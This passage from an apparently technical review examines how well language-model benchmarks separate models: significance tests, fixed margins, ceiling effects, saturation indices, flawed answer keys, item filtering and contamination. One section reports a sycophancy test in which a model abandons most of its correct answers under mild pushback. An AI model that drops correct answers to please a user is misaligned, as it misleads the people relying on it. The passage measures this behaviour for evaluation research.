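Park and Kim report that the Benjamini–Hochberg correction lowers the 97.0% only to 96.9%, and that the Bonferroni correction lowers it to 94.5%. The Bonferroni figure is less secure because it requires *p* below 0.00006, and with 2,000 resamples the smallest value above zero that their calculation can produce is 0.001. A pair passes if no resample reverses its order, which doesn't establish that *p* is as low as required. They also split the models randomly into two halves, ten times, and the separation within the halves ranged from 94.3% to 98.1%. This is good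 evidence that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual models, although every half still mixes strong and weak models.

The remaining 3% of pairs are near-ties. Qwen3-VL-2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini score within 0.7 points of each other, and the test separates none of the three pairs.

### Fixed thresholds and overlapping intervals

Some measures replace the statistical test with a fixed margin. In the Discriminability Score, Qian and colleagues count two models as different if their scores are more than 2 points apart, whatever the benchmark. One of their benchmarks, AIME 2024, is a mathematics competition with 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, so any two models that aren't tied count as different. For scores near 50%, an unpaired test would require a gap of about 25 points, or eight problems. The highest and lowest scores are only 53 points apart.

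The 2-point margin is too strict for a very large benchmark. With MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, an unpaired test can separate models that are 1.3 points apart when their scores are near 50%. The margin matches the test only at about 4,800 questions. On smaller benchmarks it counts too many pairs, which overstates how well they separate models.

A fixed margin can still help exclude gaps that are statistically reliable but too small to affect anyone's choice of model. Qian and colleagues describe theirs as the minimum meaningful difference. It is sensible to require that a gap both exceed such a margin and be statistically reliable. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* combines a 2-point practical margin with bootstrap uncertainty, and classifies only 5 of the 45 pairs in SWE-bench Verified's top ten as stable.

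Another common rule counts two models as separated if the confidence intervals of their scores don't overlap. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this rule as "Separability with Confidence" to evaluate Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult user requests with answers judged by a language model. Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of pairs among 20 leading models of the time, compared with 83.2% for AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 800 prompts, and 22.6% for MT-Bench, which has 160. MT-Bench's small size probably explains some of the difference, but AlpacaEval separated slightly fewer pairs than Arena-Hard-Auto despite being larger.

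The overlap rule accounts for noise, which a fixed margin doesn't, but it is stricter than a 95% test. If two scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 3.92 standard errors. An unpaired test requires a gap of only 2.77, and a paired test with a correlation of 0.5 requires 1.96. In the worked example, the overlap rule separates 12 pairs on suite A and 17 on suite B, compared with 15 and 21 for the plain test. The rule can also distort comparisons between benchmarks because it ignores the benefit of pairing, which varies by benchmark.

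*The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark of questions about tables, uses the same rule. The whole benchmark separates 79% of model pairs, compared with 38% and just over 71% for the two individual datasets it cites. The paper presents this as support for testing models on several varied datasets. That may be right, but pooling the examples also narrows the intervals, which would raise the percentage even if the datasets were alike.

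### Discriminative power in search-engine evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines counted separated pairs long before anyone did so for language models. They had many ways to score a list of search results and wanted to know which gave the most consistent comparisons. One early method measured how often two systems swapped ranks on a different set of queries. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics Based on the Bootstrap* (Sakai, 2006) proposed using significance tests instead. The resulting measure, discriminative power, is the share of system pairs with a statistically significant difference.

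Sakai (2007) later applied the method in *On Penalising Late Arrival of Relevant Documents in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, comparing 15 systems using a paired bootstrap with 1,000 resamples. Each system came from a different team, because two from the same team could be nearly identical. The original method tested each pair separately. NTCIR (2016), a Japanese project for evaluating search systems, says that newer software, which tests all the pairs together, is more appropriate.

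Counting separated pairs to compare scoring rules avoids some of the problems of comparing benchmarks, because the systems and queries stay the same. *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) compared five scoring rules on five collections of systems. On average, a rule based on only the first ten results separated 59% of pairs of systems, and one based on the first thousand separated 70%.

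Webber and colleagues point out that weak systems inflate these figures. SlopCodeBench shows the same problem. An unpaired test separates 44% of all its model pairs, the same share as on Cuadron and Gupta's own benchmark, but SlopCodeBench separates none of its top five models from one another. It is therefore worth reporting the share of pairs separated among the top models and among models next to each other in the ranking, as well as in the whole pool.

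They also warn that high discriminative power doesn't make a measure valid. A rule that scored systems by their names would give the same order on every set of queries, so it would have very high discriminative power, but its scores would have almost nothing to do with the quality of the search results.

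## Reading the spread when the best models near the maximum score

The five best models on suite A score between 94% and 97%, where a ceiling effect is likely. How much this effect narrows the gaps between their scores depends on how accuracy rises with ability.

### How a ceiling compresses scores

Test designers often describe the relation between ability and accuracy with a logistic curve,

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability)),

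where exp is the exponential function. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty gets 50% of the items right. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, but going from three units above the difficulty to four raises it only from 95% to 98%. The curve is just as flat at the bottom.

The table below applies this curve to an invented benchmark over five generations of models. Each generation spans two units of ability and begins where the previous one ended. Spreads and ranges are in points.

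| Generation | Ability minus difficulty | Scores | Spread within the generation | Range of all models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 to −3 | 1% to 5% | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −3 to −1 | 5% to 27% | 22 | 26 |
| 3 | −1 to 1 | 27% to 73% | 46 | 72 |
| 4 | 1 to 3 | 73% to 95% | 22 | 95 |
| 5 | 3 to 5 | 95% to 99% | 4 | 99 |

Each generation of models covers the same range of ability, but its scores span 46 points when the test's difficulty matches that ability and only 4 when the test is far too hard or far too easy. The spread among current models therefore tends to rise and then fall as models improve. The score range across all models never falls, because the old, weak models stay in the table. By the fifth generation, that range is 99 points, although the current models are almost tied.

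The simplest remedy is to calculate the spread for recent models only. *The Price of Intelligence* does this when it fits a logistic scale of capability to scores from 64 benchmarks. It uses a benchmark to connect older models with newer ones only if the scores of models released after 1 July 2024 have a standard deviation of at least 10 points. Ten benchmarks met this requirement and also had the minimum number of scores from each period.

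Real curves are usually flatter than the one above because items vary in difficulty. Guessing compresses scores further. With a guessing rate of 25%, the largest spread in the table would be 35 points instead of 46.

The standard error also shrinks near the ceiling, which partly offsets the compression. At 95% the curve is about a fifth as steep as at 50%, while the standard error is a little under half as large. The score gap produced by a small difference in ability is therefore 2.3 times smaller relative to the standard error, and detecting that difference takes about five times as many items.

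The curve can also convert scores to ability. If both suites in the worked example follow this curve, M1 and M5 are 0.72 units of ability apart on suite A and 0.98 on suite B. The score gaps of 3 and 24 points therefore correspond to fairly similar differences in ability, and most of the contrast between them comes from the ceiling. Suite B still measures the difference much more precisely, with a 95% margin of error of 0.18 units compared with 0.45 on suite A.

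### Where on the scale a test measures precisely

Item response theory applies the same curve to single items. In a common version, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the probability rises around *b*. Software estimates all three from a table of which models got which items right.

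An item says most about a model that has an even chance of answering it. Its information is

information = *a*²P(1 − P),

and the information of a whole test is the sum over its items. The standard error of a model's estimated ability is 1/√information. Plotting the sum against ability gives the test information curve, which is high where the test measures precisely and low where it is too easy or too hard.

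Suppose a test has 100 items, all with *a* = 1 and the same difficulty. For a model whose ability matches that difficulty, the information is 25 and the standard error is 0.2 units. For a model three units better, the information falls to 4.5 and the standard error rises to 0.47. For a model five units better, the standard error is 1.2 units, so the test is of little use. If half of the items were made three units harder, the standard error would be 0.26 for both of the first two models, so the test would measure the first slightly less precisely and the second almost twice as precisely.

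Arkoudas and Batzoglou fitted this statistical model to most of their ProofGrid tasks. One proof-writing item gives information of 0.58 about an AI model with an ability of 1.2, roughly the level of Gemini 3, but less than 0.08 about one with an ability of −1.0, roughly the level of Grok-3. Most of the tasks separated mid-level models very well, and several also separated the best models, but none separated the weakest models much.

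The curve is only as accurate as the item estimates used to compute it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had 24 models and up to several hundred items per task, so they estimated two numbers for each item from 24 right-or-wrong results. They added prior assumptions to keep the estimates stable, and they warn that the discrimination values are especially fragile. The theory also assumes that one main ability drives the results. An item that every model gets right provides no evidence of how easy it is, so the curve is least trustworthy above the best model in the pool, where one would want to see how much room is left.

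They also distinguish two kinds of saturation. In ceiling saturation, the top two or three models score around 95% or more. In discriminative saturation, which they consider the only kind that makes a benchmark obsolete, most models score above 90%. Suite A has both kinds, since its top three models score at least 96% and five of its seven score above 90%. It rates as strongly discriminating on their index only because of M6 and M7.

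### Humanity's Last Exam from 2025 to 2026

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have moved from the flat bottom of the curve to its middle in less than two years. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built this set of 2,500 academic questions because leading models already scored above 90% on tests such as MMLU (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026).

The low starting scores resulted from the benchmark's design. A question with an exact answer went to human reviewers only if several leading models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. More than 70,000 questions were submitted, and 13,000 passed. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* gives early scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for o1. These models were only about 5 points apart, although they differed considerably on other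 tests.

The gaps grew as models improved. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models early in the year; the best scored 40.4% and the fifth best 30.0%. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in late 2026, the best model scored 54.8% and the fifth best 44.5%. The top-five spread was about 10 points both times, although the model pools and test settings differed. So far, the spread has risen as the logistic curve predicts, but it has not clearly fallen.

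One model accounts for most of the latest spread. It leads the second-place model by 8.3 points, while the second through sixth models are within 2.2 points of each other. Scale Labs ranks models by whether their 95% confidence intervals overlap, which puts these five in a tie for second place.

The full range, 52 points across 55 models, doesn't show this bunching. The lowest score is 2.7%, the same as GPT-4o's early result, so a model from 2024 probably sets the bottom of the range. If the six best models all tied at 54.8%, the range would still be 52 points.

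The top of a leaderboard can also look closer than it is. In August 2026, the first three entries on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* were within 1.1 points of each other, at 55.5%, 54.9% and 54.4%. The second and third were the same model, Claude Opus 5, at two levels of reasoning effort.

### Ceilings below 100%

A score of 50% is normally far from the ceiling, but the gap is smaller if the answer key contains errors. A perfect model would lose points on the questions with wrong keys, so the real ceiling would be below 100%.

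Errors of this kind are easy to overlook. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, used a 28-question high-school exam as one of its tests. The researchers reviewed every multiple-choice question that no more than one model had answered correctly and found that two had wrong answer keys. With those keys, a model that got every question right would have scored at most 93%.

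Humanity's Last Exam has a much larger problem. Zhai and colleagues had experts check all 2,500 items, with help from several models. They confirmed 668 as correct, revised 1,143, and classed 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which doesn't affect scores. On the items where they changed the question or the answer, models' scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%.

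Scores on the whole test rose by 8 to 12 points, which implies that about a quarter of the items had a faulty question or answer. If a perfect model matched the old key on a fifth of those items, as the best models did, it would score about 80% on the original test, which is a rough estimate of that test's ceiling. The uncertain items could lower this estimate. But the reviewers used models to check answers, so some corrections may be biased towards answers that models tend to give, and the true ceiling may be higher.

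Correcting faulty items on Humanity's Last Exam narrowed the gap between the best and fifth-best models slightly, from 10.4 points to 10.0. In principle, such corrections should widen the spread, because items on which nobody can score shrink all the gaps between models. But the two leading models gained least from the corrections, partly because their answers had matched the faulty answer keys most often.

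A hidden ceiling also makes the usual standard error of the difference between two models too large. Suppose 200 of 1,000 items have wrong answer keys, and two models each get 790 of the other 800 right. Both score 79%, and the formula for independent scores gives their difference a standard error of 1.8 points. But both models fail the same 200 items. If their remaining errors are independent, they disagree on only about 20 items, and the correct standard error, which a paired test would use, is about 0.45 points.

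Refusals can lower the highest possible score for one model only. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. If each refusal counted as a failure and no other model answered in its place, Claude Fable 5 could score at most 91%.

The test's maintainers have begun to replace the faulty material. In September 2026, Scale Labs announced HLE-Rolling, a version with corrections and some harder questions, for use when leading models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. Artificial Analysis now uses another version, HLE-Diamond, which has 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Scores on these versions aren't directly comparable with scores on the original, so a change in spread between versions may come from the questions rather than the models.

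### The saturation index

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with its standard error:

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √*n* )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 if the first and fifth models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Values from 0.01 to 0.3 count as low saturation, values from 0.7 to 0.9 as high, and values above 0.9 as very high.

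The unusual part is the √*n*. The ordinary standard error divides by the number of items, *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root, so a benchmark with 1,000 items counts as if it had 32. This choice decides the result for suite A:

| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-five spread (points) | 3 | 24 |
| Standard error of the gap, using √*n* | 5.2 | 12.2 |
| Saturation index, using √*n* | 0.72 | 0.02 |
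| Standard error of the gap, using *n* | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Saturation index, using *n* | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

With √*n*, suite A is highly saturated, as its scores suggest, and suite B is hardly saturated at all. With ordinary standard errors, neither is saturated, because 1,000 items are enough to detect A's 3-point gap.

Akhtar and colleagues give a practical reason for using √*n*. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full *n*, the largest would have such small standard errors that they would almost never count as saturated. Some reduction in *n* is reasonable, because related items provide less evidence than independent ones, and noise from training or prompts doesn't shrink as items are added. But √*n* is a very large reduction. Clustering MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions by subject, as Kotawala did, leaves the equivalent of roughly 380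 independent questions for one pair of models, while √*n* leaves 110.

They tested how much the choice matters by replacing √*n* with *n* or with 1, which ignores test size altogether.

| Change from the standard version | Rank correlation | Benchmarks in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Size ignored | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Full *n* instead of √*n* | 0.92 | 18.3% |

Like switching from the top five models to the top three, using the full *n* keeps the order of the benchmarks fairly stable but changes many of their categories. Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stay in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

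Switching to the full *n* wouldn't fix the categories either. If five models are equally able and their errors are independent, the gap between the first and fifth averages about 1.6 times its ordinary standard error. That gap gives an index of only 0.07, which the scale classes as low saturation even though the models are equally able. Using √*n* in effect compensates for categories that are too strict, but the amount of compensation depends on the size of the test.

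The opposite error occurs with Humanity's Last Exam, which had a top-five gap of 11.4 points in this data and an index of 0.22. The gap is nearly nine times the ordinary standard error but 1.2 times the inflated one. Akhtar and colleagues treat models as statistically similar up to 1.96 standard errors, so the five models count as similar when the inflated standard error is used.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

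Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to developers repeatedly optimizing for the same tests, but they note that their data can't identify the cause.

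Benchmarks with more items had lower saturation, partly because of how the index is calculated. If the scores stay the same, multiplying the number of items by 16 doubles R, which would lower an index of 0.78 to 0.37. The finding is therefore weak evidence that large benchmarks keep models' scores further apart.

The study found no sign that keeping test questions private protects a benchmark from saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 7% to 93%. Akhtar and colleagues sensibly conclude that developers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone, but four benchmarks are far too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

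The other comparisons had larger groups. Open-ended benchmarks were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, so using expert writers may be a more promising way to make a benchmark last.

### Saturation, stagnation and convergence

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation by how close the top scores are to the maximum, but the index doesn't measure this. They use the best observed score as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated set of varied tasks, has an index of 0.99 although its leading models score only about 79%. The paper calls this stagnation in its discussion but still classes LiveBench as having very high saturation. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have plenty of room for higher scores.

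In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) used the same index to look for such cases by type of task. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Scores on most writing benchmarks levelled off well below the maximum, as did those on Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering benchmarks with ambiguous questions. Majumdar argues that some tasks have a ceiling below 100% because the prompt doesn't determine a single right answer. What counts as good writing, for instance, depends partly on the reader. This is plausible, but a plateau can't prove it, because today's models may share a weakness that later models will overcome.

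A later model can show whether models with similar scores have reached a benchmark's ceiling. The five models in second place on Humanity's Last Exam score between 44.3% and 46.5%, but another model scores 54.8%, so they are not at the ceiling.

Models can also score close together because their abilities have converged, but models with similar averages can still differ on individual tests. Aigazine, a news site, reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 scored 73 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 on version 3.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests. On one of those tests, Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues found a wider spread, with 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.4% for GPT-5.2 and 30.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Averages can also converge because some of the tests in the index have little headroom left.

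The best way to tell these explanations apart is to start with the items that all the leading models fail. If most of these items have wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording, the models are close to the real ceiling, whatever their scores. If the items are sound, better models can still score higher.

The next step is to give the same models a harder test of the same ability, or to score the existing test more strictly. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used stricter scoring on 544 simple prompts, grouped into families of four variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. Some of the widening is arithmetic, since a model that succeeds 96% of the time would pass four independent attempts in a row 85% of the time, compared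 with 92% for a model that succeeds 98% of the time. Still, someone who needs a model that rarely fails would learn more from the stricter scores.

If the models also score close together on harder tests, it is more likely that their abilities have converged, but equal totals don't guarantee equal abilities. For example, neighbouring entries on SWE-bench Verified had almost the same totals but solved different tasks. Some of those differences are due to chance, which repeated runs would reveal. The rest would mean that the agents are good at different things.

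The lack of a significant difference between the top models' scores doesn't show that they have reached a benchmark's ceiling, because the benchmark may have too few items to detect a difference. GPQA Diamond, for example, has only 198 graduate-level science questions. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, its top five models scored between 82.9% and 87.7%, but an unpaired test would need a gap of about 7 points to separate the first from the fifth. The models were still some way below the maximum, so noise was at least as much of a problem as the ceiling. When Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September 2026, it judged that the benchmark "has now been saturated".

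Scores are evidence that two models have converged only if the confidence interval for their difference is narrow enough to exclude any gap that would matter. If two models both score 60% on 1,000 items and their results on individual items have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the difference is about 3 points either way. If a 2-point gap matters, ruling it out would take about 2,300 items.

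## Checking what produces a wide spread

Harder items and stricter scoring can reveal differences between models that were hidden when scores clustered near the maximum. They can also widen the gaps between scores without measuring the tested ability any better. The cause of a wide spread is therefore worth checking.

### Items that every model answers alike

The easiest way to widen a spread is to delete items that every model gets right or every model gets wrong. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested twelve models on IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve models answered 143 of the questions correctly, and all twelve missed another 5. These 148 items, over a third of the benchmark, don't separate any two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 364 items right and DeepSeek-R1-Distill got 305, a range of 14.5 percentage points.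 On the other 258 items, they got 221 and 162 right, a range of 22.9 percentage points.

Dropping the 148 items multiplies every gap by 406/258, or 1.57. The models keep their ranks, and each pair disagrees on the same items as before, so McNemar's test gives the same results. A fixed margin can give a different result. GPT-OSS 120B leads DeepSeek-R1-Distill by 8 items, which is 1.97 points on the full benchmark and 3.1 on the shortened one, so the 2-point margin in the Discriminability Score would count these models as different only after the deletion.

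Deleting items can change a ranking that includes models whose results weren't used to choose those items. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, notes that three neighbouring pairs in SWE-bench Verified's top thirty swapped places when Liu and colleagues dropped the tasks that all or none of the top twenty had solved. The top twenty had identical results on every deleted task, so each swap must have involved at least one of the other ten entries.

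Dropping such items still makes sense, since 258 questions cost less to run than 406 and give the same comparison. But the easy questions show what all the models can do, and they might separate a weaker model added later. Reporting how many pairs of models each item separates is more informative. If *k* of twelve models get an item right, it separates *k*(12 − *k*) of the 66 pairs, which is 11 when one model differs from the rest and 36 when the models split evenly. On IndiaFinBench, the 134 items that four to nine models got right account for 69% of all disagreements between pairs.

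### Scoring rules that stretch the gaps

PRISM-VLM's overall score combines seven components. One is ordinary accuracy on single questions, and another gives credit only when a model correctly answers every question in a set of three to five about the same image. Model scores range over 32.3 points on the first and 49.4 on the second, which is about 1.5 times as wide, although the two are correlated at 0.95. Park and Kim acknowledge this and describe the second component as an amplifier of differences in accuracy.

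All-or-nothing credit widens the gaps between fairly accurate models, as does scoring that requires repeated success. If a model must answer four independent questions correctly to get any credit, scores of 80% and 90% become 41% and 66%. For models at 30% and 40%, however, the gap shrinks from 10 points to less than 2.

The wider range is slightly easier to distinguish from noise, because the standard error is about 0.6 points on both components. But each bundle requires three to five answers instead of one. If the same number of answers were used for independent single questions, the standard error of plain accuracy would roughly halve, which would more than cancel the advantage.

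The rule for combining the components has a larger effect. Park and Kim use the harmonic mean,

overall score = 7 / (1/*s*₁ + 1/*s*₂ + … + 1/*s*₇),

where *s*₁ to *s*₇ are the component scores. One component near zero makes its fraction very large and pulls the whole score down. The arithmetic means below come from the published component scores.

| Model | Lowest component | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
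|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.0 | 73.5 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6 | 28.2 | 16.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 2.1 | 48.4 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.1 | 37.5 | 6.5 |

Gemini 3 Flash has the highest score of the 42 models, and the other three have the lowest. Without those three, the range falls from 65.3 points to 49.5. If all 42 models are kept but the harmonic mean is replaced with an arithmetic mean, the range is 45.3 points. The average of the fifteen older benchmarks has a range of 32.9 points. PRISM-VLM's range is about 32 points wider, and about 20 of those points come from using the harmonic mean.

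Park and Kim defend using the harmonic mean by arguing that strength in one component shouldn't hide weakness in another. That is reasonable if a serious weakness in any component would make a model unusable. They also argue that the harmonic mean is the hardest of three averages to predict from plain accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy is 0.79, compared with 0.87 for the arithmetic mean. The second argument is weaker because adding noise or an irrelevant component would also lower the correlation.

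The width of the range mostly reflects these scoring choices, but the ranking was fairly stable in the robustness checks. The rank correlation with the main leaderboard is 0.97 for the arithmetic mean, 0.98 when bundles earn partial credit, and 0.95 when models are ranked by their lowest component alone. Gemini 3 Flash stays first under every averaging method tested, though some models move by up to ten places.

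Leaving out the sycophancy component, which measures whether a model sticks to a correct answer under pressure, changes the ranking most (a correlation of 0.89 with the full ranking). The model first receives a request to reconsider, then an expression of doubt, and finally a suggested false answer. It fails the item if it changes its answer at any step. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores only 7.8%, but it changed 69% of its correct answers before seeing any false suggestion. Park and Kim also calculated how often models resisted the false answer itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 77.6% if items on which it changed its answer earlier count as successes, and 28.6% if those items are excluded. Using these figures would raise its overall score from 31 to between 51 and 61.

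The original definition and the more generous alternative both separate at least 95% of model pairs, so counting separated pairs can't show which one measures sycophancy better.

### Items chosen to separate models

Developers often choose test items based on how a set of models performs on them. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) describes a revision of MMLU with more college-level problems and ten answer options per question instead of four. Its developers also dropped MMLU questions that too many models on a panel had answered correctly. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo grew from 1 point on MMLU to 9 on the new test. Because the developers made these changes together, the wider gap doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

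*AutoBencher* (2024) describes a system that searches for datasets that are novel, difficult and good at separating existing models. Its datasets were 22% more difficult than ones written by people, but widened the gaps between models by only 1% on average. Their model rankings also agreed less with those of existing benchmarks. The paper counts this lower agreement as novelty, but a test that measured its subject badly would also produce it.

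Selecting questions by how models performed on them can produce a score gap that is due to luck. Suppose two equally good models each have a 50% chance of answering any of 1,000 questions correctly, independently of each other. On about 250 questions, the first model will be right and the second wrong. On a benchmark made of those questions, the first model scores 100% and the second 0%, but both would score about 50% if they answered again. Real filters are much milder, but those that favour questions with large gaps between models have the same bias.

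A filter that removes easy items also puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage. In an example from Li, a panel of four models keeps an item if fewer than two of them solve it. If exactly one of the other three solves an item, the item stays when the fourth model fails it and is removed when the fourth model solves it. The fourth model's answer can therefore lower its own score on the finished benchmark but never raise it. This widens the gap between a weak panel and stronger models outside it, but narrows the gap between a panel of the strongest models and the weaker models outside it.

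Li found that this penalty can extend beyond the answers used for voting. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the penalty also affected the panel models' answers to prompts in another format. Filling half the panel with one line of models slightly disadvantaged related models that hadn't voted. The Llama 2 line had half the votes in MMLU-Pro's filter. On the MMLU questions that remained, the order of models changed more than on comparison sets of similar difficulty, mainly for descendants of Llama 2 and models near the guessing rate. Li found no clear reversals among the panel models and systems unrelated to them, so this is probably a minor problem when comparing today's leading models.

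Li also describes earlier research in which item selection had a larger effect. Researchers sorted new questions from BBH and MuSR by two features that predicted whether Llama or Qwen descendants would do better. The two families were nearly tied, but choosing questions by these features produced gaps of six to eleven points in either direction.

Other evidence is more reassuring. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes an experiment in which, each round, six models were used to choose questions about Taiwan and a seventh was tested on them. Selection reduced scores by 8–16%, but the held-out models ranked in the same order as on the full set. The filter was mild, though, because it dropped only questions that all six models had answered correctly. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) found that difficult texts separated and ranked models better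 than random ones, but choosing the texts on which models' scores varied most was less reliable.

Qian and colleagues widened the spread of scores by selecting benchmark items, but only some of the widening carried over to models not used for the selection. They kept about 35% of the items in their fifteen benchmarks, favouring items that separated models well and on which larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. Among the eleven models used for the selection, the range of average scores grew from 40.6 points to 77.1. Among three held-out models, it grew only from 43.3 to 49.7. The weakest of these three scored about 4% and had almost no room to fall, but the gap between the other two grew from 16.6 points to 27.9. The 77.1-point range therefore probably exaggerates the spread to expect among new models. The held-out models were also a fairly easy test of whether the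 widening carries over, because they have the same architecture as three of the eleven.

### Format failures and refusals

A model can find the right answer and still lose the point because of how it writes it. Pall scored the same IndiaFinBench answers in three ways:

| Scoring rule | Range (points) | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 14.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1-Distill |
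| Verdict of a language model | 7.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 3 4B |
| Right if either accepts it | 3.9 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill and LLaMA-3.3-70B | Gemma 3 4B |

String matching gives almost twice the range of scores that the language model's verdicts give, and the two rankings have a correlation of −0.27. With only twelve models, the negative correlation could easily be chance, but there is no sign of agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks tenth by string matching and first by the verdicts.

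Gemini 2.5 Pro also has the lowest string-matching score on the numerical questions, which have the widest range of any task at 35.9 points. Pall concludes that these questions separate models best, but format may account for much of their spread. The prompt told models to show their calculation steps, and the extra numbers can prevent a correct answer from matching the reference. Once Pall accounted for task and model, length didn't predict whether the language model grader would accept an answer that string matching had rejected, so length is not the whole explanation.

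The language model's judgments can also be wrong. It disagreed with a second model on 174 answers, and a human reviewer agreed with it on only 43% of them. The combined rule narrows the range partly because it can only raise scores. String matching is still the right choice for a company whose software reads answers in a fixed format, because that software would reject the same answers string matching does.

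Limits on answer length are another possible cause. Pall's original limits ran from 200 to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and one model had no limit. When Pall reran eleven of the models with a limit of 512, ten scores changed by at most 4.2 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill gained 10.6 points, nearly three-quarters of the original range of scores. Its original limit was the highest, so truncated answers don't explain the gain, and Pall does not identify the cause.

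PRISM-VLM also has a likely format failure. In one component, models must pick the accurate caption from a pair. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny scores 6.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because it failed to name either caption on most items. Guessing on this component would have raised its overall score from 16.0 to 22.4.

Refusals pose a similar problem. If they count as failures, part of the spread reflects how cautious the models are. Park and Kim instead exclude items without a usable response, such as refusals and technical errors. These make up as much as 3.7% of one model's items. Excluding them avoids treating a server error as a lack of ability, but it can raise the score of a model that refuses questions it would have got wrong. Reporting the spread both ways shows whether the choice matters.

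### Contamination and unequal preparation

Contamination means that test items or their answers were in a model's training data. It widens the spread if it mainly helps the leading models and narrows it if it mainly helps the weaker ones.

In *STEM*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) look for contamination in the results of eight Qwen3 models of increasing size. They expect larger models to get right every item that a smaller one does, so they treat an item as probably contaminated if a smaller model gets it right and a larger one gets it wrong. By this standard, 66% of GPQA items are abnormal, compared with 13% in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

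This is weak evidence of contamination because guessing produces the same pattern. If eight models all guess on a four-option question, their results will break the expected order 85% of the time. GPQA is a difficult multiple-choice test, so it would likely have many abnormal items even if no model had seen it. Guessing rarely works on GSM8K, where models have to write the answer themselves.

Fresh items provide a better check. Park and Kim recalculated their scores from the five components that use newly written material, and the new ranking correlated at 0.99 with the original. This suggests that memorization has little effect on the ranking, although two of the five components still depend on the answer to the original question.

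Models can also differ in preparation even if none has seen the test items. One may have been trained on many similar questions and another on very few. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to equalize preparation across 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's own training data before testing it, which produced 1,464 trained models.

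Benchmarks ranked models much more similarly after this training. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order rose from about 76% to 88%. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The increase was especially large for NQ-Open, a question-answering test, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

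The extra training might have created this agreement by making the models more alike. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models, before the extra training, by how well they predicted ordinary text published in 2025, after the models' release. For base models, this ranking had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after training, which is good evidence that the agreement reflects differences the models already had. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51.

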